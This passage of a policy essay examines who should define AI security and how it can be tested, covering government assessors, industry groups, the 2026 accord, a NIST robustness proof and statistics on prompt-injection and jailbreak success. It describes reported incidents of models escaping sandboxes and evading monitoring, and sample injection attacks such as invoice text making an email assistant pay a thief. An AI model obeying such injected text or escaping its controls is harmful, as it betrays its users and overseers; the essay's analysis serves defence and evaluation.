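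Liu would have the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do technical work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and restrictions on outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services under the FedRAMP programme.

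Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. Publishing the criteria would take little effort and reveal very little. For example, a rule that operators of regional power grids may qualify would not reveal which operators have a model or how they use it. Published criteria would also make it harder for officials to favour companies they like.

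The NSA's supporters could answer that its director already has to consult other officials, and that another assessor would take up part of a 30-day review. Liu concedes that the extra step takes time and resources but considers this manageable. Consultation is a weak substitute because the other officials can advise the director without having to check the results themselves. But the proposed assessors would be more independent of AI companies than of the government, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would appoint them. They would therefore probably be better at finding technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

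Such pressure is a reasonable worry because the NSA also wants to use the models it assesses. In a June memorandum, the president told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Pentagon has also been in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which it labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax restrictions on some military uses. There is no evidence that this has affected any test result, but Anthropic would have reason to want a second opinion if the NSA put an Anthropic model above the threshold.

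Congress could in principle provide one, since it oversees the NSA. In practice, even well-placed senators have complained that they cannot tell how the administration judges models. They include Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) requests an unclassified answer about the administration's process and standards, with a classified annex if necessary. That seems a reasonable way to inform the public while protecting classified information.

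Secrecy may also have spread beyond the NSA. In June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told NIST's testing centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The British institute published its count of unauthorised actions on the same day the White House briefed companies on its unpublished framework. At least one government, then, thinks it can reveal a good deal about its tests.

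### The letter from Senators Cantwell and Rounds

Cantwell and Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity, proposed a broader arrangement in October. They wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the White House task force on AI, and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, dated 13 October, summarises the letter.

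The senators want NIST and its testing centre, CAISSI, to speed up work on safety and security standards for advanced AI. They ask the administration to make sure CAISSI has enough money and expertise. They also want CAISSI, the Department of Energy and its national laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks, with qualified outside organisations adding to the government's capacity.

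This would change what is tested as well as who tests it. The senators cite "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models escaped sandboxes, bypassed safeguards, evaded monitoring or took other unexpected actions. Companies and researchers were still examining these incidents, so it is largely unclear how many were serious. Standards for safety and security could cover such behaviour, which a benchmark of hacking ability would not be designed to detect.

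NIST does not gather foreign intelligence, so it cannot know as much as the NSA about what foreign hackers can do. Adding testers would also give more people access to unreleased models, and might mean reviewing the same model several times. These are good reasons to leave the classified hacking test with the NSA, but much weaker reasons to let it decide what AI security means, because NIST can publish terms and criteria without knowing the test's secret tasks. The two agencies have already worked together in this way on the public October guidance about control incidents.

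Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, told reporters that oversight of frontier AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". But a civilian agency is not necessarily independent. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is part of the Commerce Department. If the White House can direct the centre's work informally, moving the definition there would make it easier for the public to read but would not protect it from political influence.

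## The case for leaving the definition to companies and standards groups

Many companies and specialist groups already work without the kind of common definition that a security agency or cross-sector forum would try to write. They write guidance for the systems they build, buy or defend, give each document its own scope, and revise it when attackers find a new method. Supporters of this approach doubt that a single definition could suit every user or stay current for long, and they point out that ordinary cybersecurity already covers much of the subject.

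### Different definitions for different uses

A definition of AI security broad enough to cover both a hospital and a developer of frontier models would not help either decide what to test first. A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays has to protect patient records and keep intruders from altering the images, while the developer has to stop thieves from copying its models' weights and keep its agents inside their sandboxes.

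The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reached a similar conclusion about guidance. Its *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* compares a functional approach with one that follows a system's life cycle and one that starts from threats. It concludes that "no single framework will satisfactorily capture all safety and security considerations", but advises developers and policymakers to begin with the functional approach, which builds on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Organisations that need different guidance can evidently still share a starting point, which in this case came from a government institute.

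Some of the industry's critics also think that context matters. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, an April 2025 paper from the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI with aircraft. Aviation authorities approve each design under specific airworthiness requirements, and nobody has a standard test for a "generic" vehicle. By the same reasoning, a bank would learn little about the security of its email assistant from a certificate that a language model is secure in general. But regulators write the requirements in aviation, so the need for different requirements in different contexts does not show that manufacturers should write them.

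### How CoSAI works

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is the main attempt by AI companies to write security guidance together. Two Google security executives, Adkins and Venables (2024), announced it in July 2024 in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* and called for standards that could "keep pace" with AI's growth. The other founders included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. CoSAI operates under OASIS Open, a non-profit consortium that publishes technical standards.

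OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) reported that the coalition had more than 40 partner organisations in February 2026. Besides model developers, its premier sponsors included the accounting firm EY, the payments company PayPal, and security companies such as Trend Micro and Zscaler.

Any developer can take part in the Coalition for Secure AI's (CoSAI) technical work for free, and sponsors pay the costs. OASIS Open describes CoSAI as a meeting place for industry, government and academia, and Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group* (2024) reported at the launch that academics would help oversee the work through a technical steering committee. But the co-chairs CoSAI lists come from companies, with Google and Cisco leading the governing board and IBM and Anthropic leading the steering committee. University researchers can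 help write documents, but companies have more say over which ones CoSAI writes.

CoSAI's stated scope is to help people build, integrate, deploy and operate AI systems securely. Its charter mentions model theft, data poisoning and prompt injection, and MeriTalk's *Tech Biggies Launch Secure by Design AI Coalition* quotes a list of risks that includes these as well as "scaled abuse" and inference attacks. CoSAI's first three workstreams cover the supply chain (where models and software come from), a taxonomy of risks and controls, and how defenders can plan for the effects of AI, including its use by attackers. A security team might therefore use CoSAI's advice to prepare for AI-written phishing emails, although the charter excludes generating such emails from CoSAI's scope.

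CoSAI has since added a fourth workstream, on secure designs for AI agents. One advantage of this approach is that its members could take up the new subject without first agreeing on what AI security means. In January, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) also released a security taxonomy for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools and data. The taxonomy came about 14 months after Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024, which was a long wait for developers who were already connecting agents to their email. ETSI's threat ontology took longer, appearing more than two years after ETSI set up its group, but it covered a much broader subject.

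### OWASP's lists of risks

OWASP publishes a list of ten risks for applications built on language models and another for AI agents. For the first language-model list, in 2023, contributors described 43 possible threats and voted in several rounds to cut them to ten. Small teams then refined the entries, and OWASP invited public comments. Its older list for web applications relies mostly on data from tests of real software. Voting is sensible when such data hardly exist, but the resulting list reflects contributors' worries more than how often attackers succeed.

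Prompt injection ranked first in both the 2023 and 2025 lists, but much else changed. The 2025 list has no separate entry for model theft, and its new entries include leaks of the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, and weaknesses in the databases that many applications search for relevant text. In December 2025 OWASP added the list for agents, which covers risks such as attackers redirecting an agent's goal or corrupting its memory.

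A definition that listed the main attacks of 2023 would have needed revision within two years. Leaving such lists out would avoid this problem, so it is not a reason to do without a definition. The definition could state which assets, attackers and harms AI security covers, and OWASP could go on changing its list of attacks every year or two.

The 2025 edition also includes misinformation, meaning false answers that users may rely on. Misinformation can occur without an attacker, so Lin and colleagues would call it a safety problem. Developers probably benefit from seeing it on the list, whether it is called safety or security.

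### Whether terms drift whatever people agree

A joint definition would be of little use if people soon stopped following it. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe how this happened to the word "safety". Concept creep is a psychology term for the gradual widening of words about harm to cover new kinds of harm or milder ones. They compared safety science's definition with how people now discuss AI, and found both changes. AI safety has come to include systemic injustice and existential risk, which are new kinds of harm, and effects on mental wellbeing, which are milder. They take no position on whether this is progress for the design of AI systems, but think it has both benefits and drawbacks for society, policy, industry and research.

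Safety science already had a definition of "safety", but other people still used the word more broadly. This gives some support to the claim that terms drift, but it is a poor test of a joint definition because many of the people who widened the term had never agreed to the old one. In 2019 the IAEA was still using its own definitions of nuclear safety and nuclear security, which regulators and plant operators depend on. A definition of AI security might similarly last among people whose contracts or licences refer to it, while politicians and journalists used the term as they liked.

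Drift can also narrow scope, as it did when ISO replaced "failures" with "compromises" between the draft and published versions of its AI security standard. An organisation that controls a text can decide what the words mean there, even if it has no influence over how people use them elsewhere.

### How much ordinary cybersecurity covers

MeriTalk's *ITI Unveils New AI Security Policy Recommendations* reports that ITI, a technology trade association, wants policymakers to use existing cybersecurity practices where these are sufficient. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI developers set up, gives examples such as penetration tests, in which specialists simulate an attack on a company's systems, and bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders who report weaknesses. Both are much older than chatbots, and a company can use them to protect a model's weights without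 defining AI security.

Trade groups have an interest in recommending what their members already do, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation without that interest, also thinks known practices would have prevented much of the trouble in the summer of 2026. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, published on 16 November, McKinney and Python (2026) write that large technology companies neglected basic precautions when they tested frontier models on systems connected to the internet. They think ordinary security protocols would probably have prevented the breaches, whose victims included Hugging Face and the website of Australia's healthcare system.

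In September, the EFF had cited reports on the Hugging Face incident as evidence that two of those precautions, stronger sandboxing and monitoring, could have prevented or limited it (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026, *EFF to Lawmakers*). A sandbox with no route to the internet keeps an agent from reaching other people's servers, whatever it tries. Monitoring alerts staff to unexpected connections in time to cut them. An engineer can set up both without deciding whether an escaping agent is a safety or a security problem.

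Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, agrees that the cause was faulty test environments, not models outsmarting the people who tested them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* instead emphasizes that models circumvented controls meant to isolate them, during tests in which OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI's controls could have been weaker than established practice required.

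The EFF's evidence counts against the argument that companies should define AI security because the people who build and defend AI systems learn fastest. Companies were in the best position to learn about the incidents, but McKinney and Python write that developers did not detect most of them until long afterwards, because they monitored their tests poorly.

The EFF does not want to leave the matter to companies either. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues recommend that any new legislation close gaps in existing law, so that AI companies cannot take unreasonable risks with the public's security. Thallam suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents. Both proposals would make companies more accountable without needing an agreed new definition of the whole field.

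Known practice has limits, however. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, warns in a July working draft (ekr 2026) that "It is not known how to completely secure agentic AI systems". Any text from a third party can make an agent's behaviour untrustworthy, so the best current practice is to assume the agent will misbehave and limit the damage. According to the National Law Review's summary, guidance on agents from the United States and its allies combines familiar measures, such as continuous monitoring, with training techniques that go beyond standard practice.

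For the email assistant, limiting the damage might mean requiring its owner to approve every payment to a new account. The assistant could still obey hidden text in an invoice, but the thief would not get the money unless the owner approved the payment. This would not stop an owner who asks the assistant for scam letters.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary agreement on how they would control frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. President Trump signed as well and published the two-page text on his social media platform. It has four layers:

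1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
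3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The arrangement resembles the way large companies check their accounts, except that a financial auditor compares the accounts with published accounting rules that the company did not write. The signatories had no such common rules for AI, and agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Until those standards exist, an auditor may find that a company's controls work as designed but be unable to say whether the design was good enough.

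The phrase "in unintended ways" is also hard to apply. Suppose a developer tells an agent to solve a hacking exercise by any means, and the agent breaks into another company to find the answer. The developer did not want the break-in, but its instructions arguably allowed it. The October definition of a control incident handles such cases somewhat better because it refers to the limits the operator had set.

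The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported on the day that its scope and enforcement were unclear. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

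Five of the six signatories, all but xAI, have also joined CoSAI. These companies focus on attacks against AI systems in one group and on harm done by AI systems in the other. They seem able to work with both meanings, which supports the view that a single definition is unnecessary. It also means that "the industry's definition" of AI security could refer to either.

According to Mascellino, the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but others wanted that sooner. Eight days after the signing, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argued in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the law should cover development and testing, because the summer's incidents involved unreleased models. The following week, Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Cantwell and Rounds were urging the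 administration to mandate standards and independent testing.

In November, 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety. Smalley (2026) writes in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that they want "targeted" legislation and will ask developers, independent experts and officials to help work it out. Even OpenAI, which signed the accord, has asked for more than it provides. The company wants governments to require developers, hosting services and users to secure the AI systems they control.

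### Companies judged by their own definitions

A company that defines AI security can choose a standard it already meets. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that "companies are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous". It proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

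Khlaaf and Myers West describe how word choice can lower a standard. They accuse AI companies and many AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing the established methods and terms of safety engineering with vaguer ones. The old words still suggest rigorous testing, so officials may approve a system on weaker evidence than they realise.

One of their examples is the safety case, which in safety engineering is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Engineers need to know beforehand how much risk is acceptable. For the strictest class of safety equipment, for example, the chance of failure when needed must be no more than 0.01%. Khlaaf and Myers West found AI developers using the term for claims like a model would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a figure or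 defining a catastrophe. They also criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to help set a target, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target set in advance.

Another example is red teaming. In cybersecurity, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds, but in AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. A company can truthfully report that it has red-teamed its chatbot without checking whether its staff would notice an intruder.

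Khlaaf and Myers West base their argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and society should decide how much risk to accept. A company that defines both the danger and the acceptable level of it takes on society's role as well as the experts'.

They show convincingly that the terms have changed, but the reason is harder to establish. Fearnley and Habli found a similar departure from safety science, and their explanation holds even if nobody planned it. Some AI researchers may have borrowed familiar words without knowing their technical meaning. The motive matters less to an official who relies on a safety case, because the evidence is equally weak whether or not the change was deliberate.

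Supporters of industry standards reply that CoSAI does much of its work in public repositories, so outsiders can criticise it more easily than the White House's unpublished testing framework. They add that its members have different interests. For example, a payments company that buys AI models has good reason to want strict requirements for the developers who sell them. But the pensioners who might receive scam letters written by an AI assistant are not members, and few of them would have time to comment on technical drafts.

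Having government define AI security would not necessarily restore the older meanings either. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise the UK AI Security Institute and a US Defense Department task force for relying on the same kind of capability tests that the companies use. Officials who depend on developers for expertise may also adopt their vocabulary.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments build on the standards and practices emerging in industry but keep authority over the requirements. This answers much of the objection, because companies could supply terms and methods without deciding how much protection is enough. Although Microsoft helped to found CoSAI, its proposal accepts that companies should not make the final decision. Mandatory government testing before release would cover only models "at the true frontier", so the buyer of an ordinary email assistant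 would still depend mostly on the supplier's own tests and on outside assessors.

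## Whether AI security can be defined so that it can be tested

A buyer who relies on a supplier's security tests needs them to measure how secure the system is. In Goldman's report on the April forum in Arlington, Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning points out that today's benchmarks tend to measure how well AI systems perform security tasks rather than how secure the systems are. For example, a model could be excellent at finding flaws in software and still follow an instruction, hidden in an invoice, to pay a thief.

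### Tests of skill and tests of resistance

Cybench measures hacking skill by giving AI agents exercises from hacking competitions and counting how many they solve. The NSA's classified benchmark also measures hacking ability. An agent with a high score could help defenders or be dangerous in the wrong hands, but the score doesn't measure whether an attacker could take over the agent.

The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark measures resistance. The security company Gray Swan built it from the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The competition had 41 scenarios with agents that use online tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the agent has an ordinary task and the attacker controls one piece of text that the agent will read. In one, the user asks about urgent emails, and the attacker tries to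 make the agent mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

In the competition, a model's capability was only weakly correlated with its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was highly capable but the most vulnerable of the 13 models. A capability score therefore can't replace a score for resistance to attack, or vice versa. A buyer may want both, because a hijacked agent can do more damage if it is good at hacking.

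McGraw's distinction roughly matches the two meanings of AI security. Tests of skill concern what a model could do to people, while tests of resistance concern how well it withstands attack. A supplier who says that a model "did well on a security benchmark" could mean either kind of test.

### What NIST's proof rules out

Even a good test of resistance cannot show that a system will withstand every attack. On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) defines security as an AI system's ability to withstand attacks meant to force it to break its operator's policy.

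The proof covers attacks through prompts. Vassilev assumes that everything an AI system does is computation and that the operator enforces its policy with a finite set of rules, which he calls checkers. He starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length. Such a system has infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text.

Vassilev adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Chaitin's version depends on the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A short program can print "ab" a million times, but a text without any pattern needs a program about as long as itself. The number of short programs is finite, and each prints at most one text, so infinitely many forbidden prompts have no short program that prints them.

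Suppose a checker could prove that a particular forbidden prompt can only be printed by a program of more than a billion characters. Somebody could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which it finds such a proof. This search program would be far shorter than a billion characters, so it would have printed a prompt that no program of its length can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove such a fact, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

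Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the checker cannot prove a fact about the length of a program, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing that fact. For example, a chatbot that refused every prompt would be perfectly robust, though useless. The claim that attackers can always get past a useful system's guardrails therefore needs other support.

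Vassilev points to the ambiguity of language. For example, a historian, a student of cryptography and a thief might all ask how people break the encryption that banks use. A guardrail that stops the thief may also stop the other two. Real systems limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but Vassilev notes that there are not enough resources on Earth to test them all.

The proof does not rule out defenses that make attacks very difficult. It gives attackers no method for finding a successful prompt and no estimate of how long the search would take. It also does not apply to a thief who copies a model's weights with a stolen password. Nor does it make every harm possible. For example, an email assistant with no connection to a payment system cannot pay a thief, whatever instructions are hidden in the text it reads.

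In NIST's announcement, Vassilev recommends that red teams keep looking for new attacks, that developers keep updating their guardrails, and that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. He wants to reach the point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Burglary ratings for safes follow a similar principle, since they state how many minutes a safe withstood an attack with specified tools.

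Defining security by the attacker's cost is better than defining it by a single passed test, which shows only that a system resisted the attacks tried that day. But testers have to compare that cost with a particular attacker's resources. A fraudster hoping to steal $500 will give up long before a foreign intelligence agency does. The cost can also fall after the test if someone publishes a new method or a better model makes attacks easier to write. Vassilev told Goldman that attacks will become difficult and costly only if businesses invest in maintaining their defences. A buyer therefore needs to know both how the system performed in the test and what the supplier will do afterwards.

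### Which attacks count

Testers who define AI security differently can report different but correct attack success rates for the same assistant. Suppose they try 500 prompt injections, of which 10 succeed, and 500 jailbreaks, of which 40 succeed. If AI security means protecting the assistant's owner from outsiders, only the injections count and the rate is 2%. A tester concerned with misuse by the owner would count only the jailbreaks and report 8%. Lin and colleagues would count both and report 50 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 5%.

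The combined figure also depends on the mix of attacks. With 900 injections and 100 jailbreaks, the same success rates would produce 18 + 8 = 26 successes, or 2.6%. A supplier could improve its score by running more of the attacks that its product handles well.

Averages can also hide differences in harm. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five of the attackers' goals ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The success rate averaged 57% but varied widely between goals. The file theft succeeded less often than average, although it would do far more harm than the email.

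Testers also have to decide what counts as harm. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a large jailbreak study whose 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Ten requests were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate it in only one case. Seven cases were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The study would have counted a helpful answer to either of those two as a successful attack.

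Mistakes in marking the answers can distort comparisons too. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time, and an automated judge marks 80% of each system's answers correctly. But its mistakes differ between the systems. On the first, it correctly marks 90% of the successful attacks and counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it correctly marks 76% of the successful attacks and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer, although both are equally vulnerable.

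### How many attempts the attacker gets

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a success rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A supplier could truthfully say that its assistant resists 99% of attacks, even though most attackers who try a hundred times will get through.

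Researchers have compared the success rates of jailbreak methods without allowing for the number of tries each method had. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

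They also tried simply repeating harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, using a setting that made its answers more random. Within 50 tries, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best specialised method in an earlier study had reached 88% with about the same number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the specialised method's apparent success may have come from repetition.

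The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Suppose testers attack two assistants in 100 different scenarios. Every attempt on the first assistant has a 1% chance of success. Attempts on the second always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99. The average success rate per attempt is 1% for both assistants. But after 100 attempts at each scenario, the testers will have succeeded in about 63 scenarios against the first assistant and only one against the second.

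Published results suggest that real systems are somewhere in between. The table compares the formula with results for three Claude models, as reported by The Decoder, VentureBeat and Anthropic. Anthropic's figures come from its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's testing. All four rows describe prompt injection, but they come from three different tests, so they don't show whether one model is more secure than another.

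| Model and test | Success per attempt | Number of attempts | Breaches predicted by the formula | Breaches observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| The same test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen, no added safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, no added safeguards (Anthropic) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |

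The formula predicts too many breaches in every row, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. The single-attempt figures are still a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. Opus 5 resisted more than 99% of individual attempts in the coding test, but the attacker succeeded at least once in almost a third of the scenarios.

The formula could also predict too few breaches if attackers learn from their failures. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a test of this with 100 requests. An attacking model had ten turns to jailbreak its target and could see whether its earlier tries had worked. The researchers applied the formula to each request separately, which avoids mixing easy and hard cases. In the first experiments, the attacking model did no better than the formula predicted for ten independent repetitions of its first turn.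 But a skilled person might learn more from failure than that model did.

Attempts against different customers may not be independent either. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If all the owners use the same assistant, an email that works on one will probably work on many others. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that somebody notices the attack. Testers can avoid some of this guesswork by reporting the results they observed after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

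### What happens when attackers adapt

Many tests use a fixed list of known attacks. These tests are easy to repeat but can make a system look more secure than it is. When CAISI tested one model in 2025, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. American and British red teamers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. They tested the new attacks on different tasks from those used to develop them, so the attacks did more than exploit peculiarities of the original tasks.

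*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated searches, training by trial and error, and a competition with more than 500 people. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Known attacks succeeded against this defence as little as 1% of the time, but an adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

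Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken. Their test is demanding, but it doesn't measure how hard a defence is to break, which is what matters under Vassilev's approach. A defence that takes a week to break may be good enough for a system that protects little of value.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) comes closer to measuring cost because it reports results for different budgets. The most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget. The attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, so running such attacks may not require hiring a human expert. Attacks were stronger when the attacker could see the target's reasoning, so a test report should also state whether it could.

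Adaptive attacks can even change which defence looks best. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compared defences for AI agents that use websites. On one type of agent, ordinary attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time against a defence called SnapGuard and 70.4% against another called DeAction. Adaptive attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time against SnapGuard and 74.1% against DeAction. A buyer who saw only the results for ordinary attacks would have chosen SnapGuard, although DeAction did slightly better against adaptive ones.

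A developer's own results can change within a few months too. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. In September, it reported 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. Gray Swan had since enlarged the benchmark's set of attacks from 1,130 in 28 scenarios to 1,804 in 37. The September test also passed some requests to an older model when a safety filter intervened, as Anthropic's products do. Because the tests differed, the increase doesn't show that Opus 5 had become less secure.

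In Anthropic's September results, the ranking of two models also depended on the test. Claude Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark, where an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success. But in a coding test with an attacker trained on the same scenarios, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually know less about their target and can't try so often without risking detection. Which result matters more depends on what the buyer will use the model for and who is likely to attack it.

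Tests also become outdated when models improve. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 1.8 million attacks on agents that used 22 leading models, and Vassilev describes the attacks' success rate as nearly perfect. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on the resulting benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A top score therefore no longer distinguishes one Claude model from the next.

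### What testers mean by red teaming

A supplier who reports that a system has "passed red teaming" tells the buyer very little. Feffer and colleagues found that the instructions for such exercises vary widely, and Khlaaf and Myers West showed that the term has a different meaning in cybersecurity. Chouldechova and colleagues add that people within AI use red teaming for two purposes: to find examples of what can go wrong, including problems nobody had thought of, and to produce measurements they can compare.

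These purposes call for different methods. A tester looking for surprises should follow up anything unusual and may reasonably spend a whole day on one promising weakness. This makes the success rate almost meaningless, because it depends on where the tester chose to look. A fair comparison requires giving every system the same kinds of attack and the same number of attempts, but this may miss the surprises.

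AI companies also differ in how they test. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI used single attempts and repeated fixes for GPT-5. VentureBeat later found, based partly on documents from April and May 2026, that Anthropic published prompt-injection results for four kinds of use, while OpenAI published a single score for known attacks on connections to other services. Meta used a public benchmark of 97 tasks, and Google had published no prompt-injection results for the models in question. A buyer could not have ranked the four companies from these documents.

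Test results also depend on who the attackers are. In Gray Swan's competition, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A company that tests a strong model only with attacks developed against a weak one will therefore probably overestimate the strong model's security.

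### What a testable definition must state

"This assistant is secure" cannot be tested, but a narrower claim can. A supplier might say:

> In tests completed on 1 December 2026, an outsider who could email the assistant's owner but could not see the assistant's replies made 100 attempts in each of 200 simulated inboxes. The assistant paid money into an unapproved account in two of the inboxes.

This claim identifies the asset (the owner's money), the attacker (an outsider who can send email), the budget (100 attempts per inbox), the harm (an unapproved payment) and the date. Another tester could repeat the test and find that the supplier was wrong. The budget could also include time, money or computing power. Alongside the date, the claim should list the versions of the model and safeguards, because either may change without the product getting a new name.

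A definition of the whole field cannot contain all these details, because they differ between products. But it could require anyone who claims an AI system is secure to state the five items. Companies could then keep separate tests for separate products, and buyers could see what each test left out.

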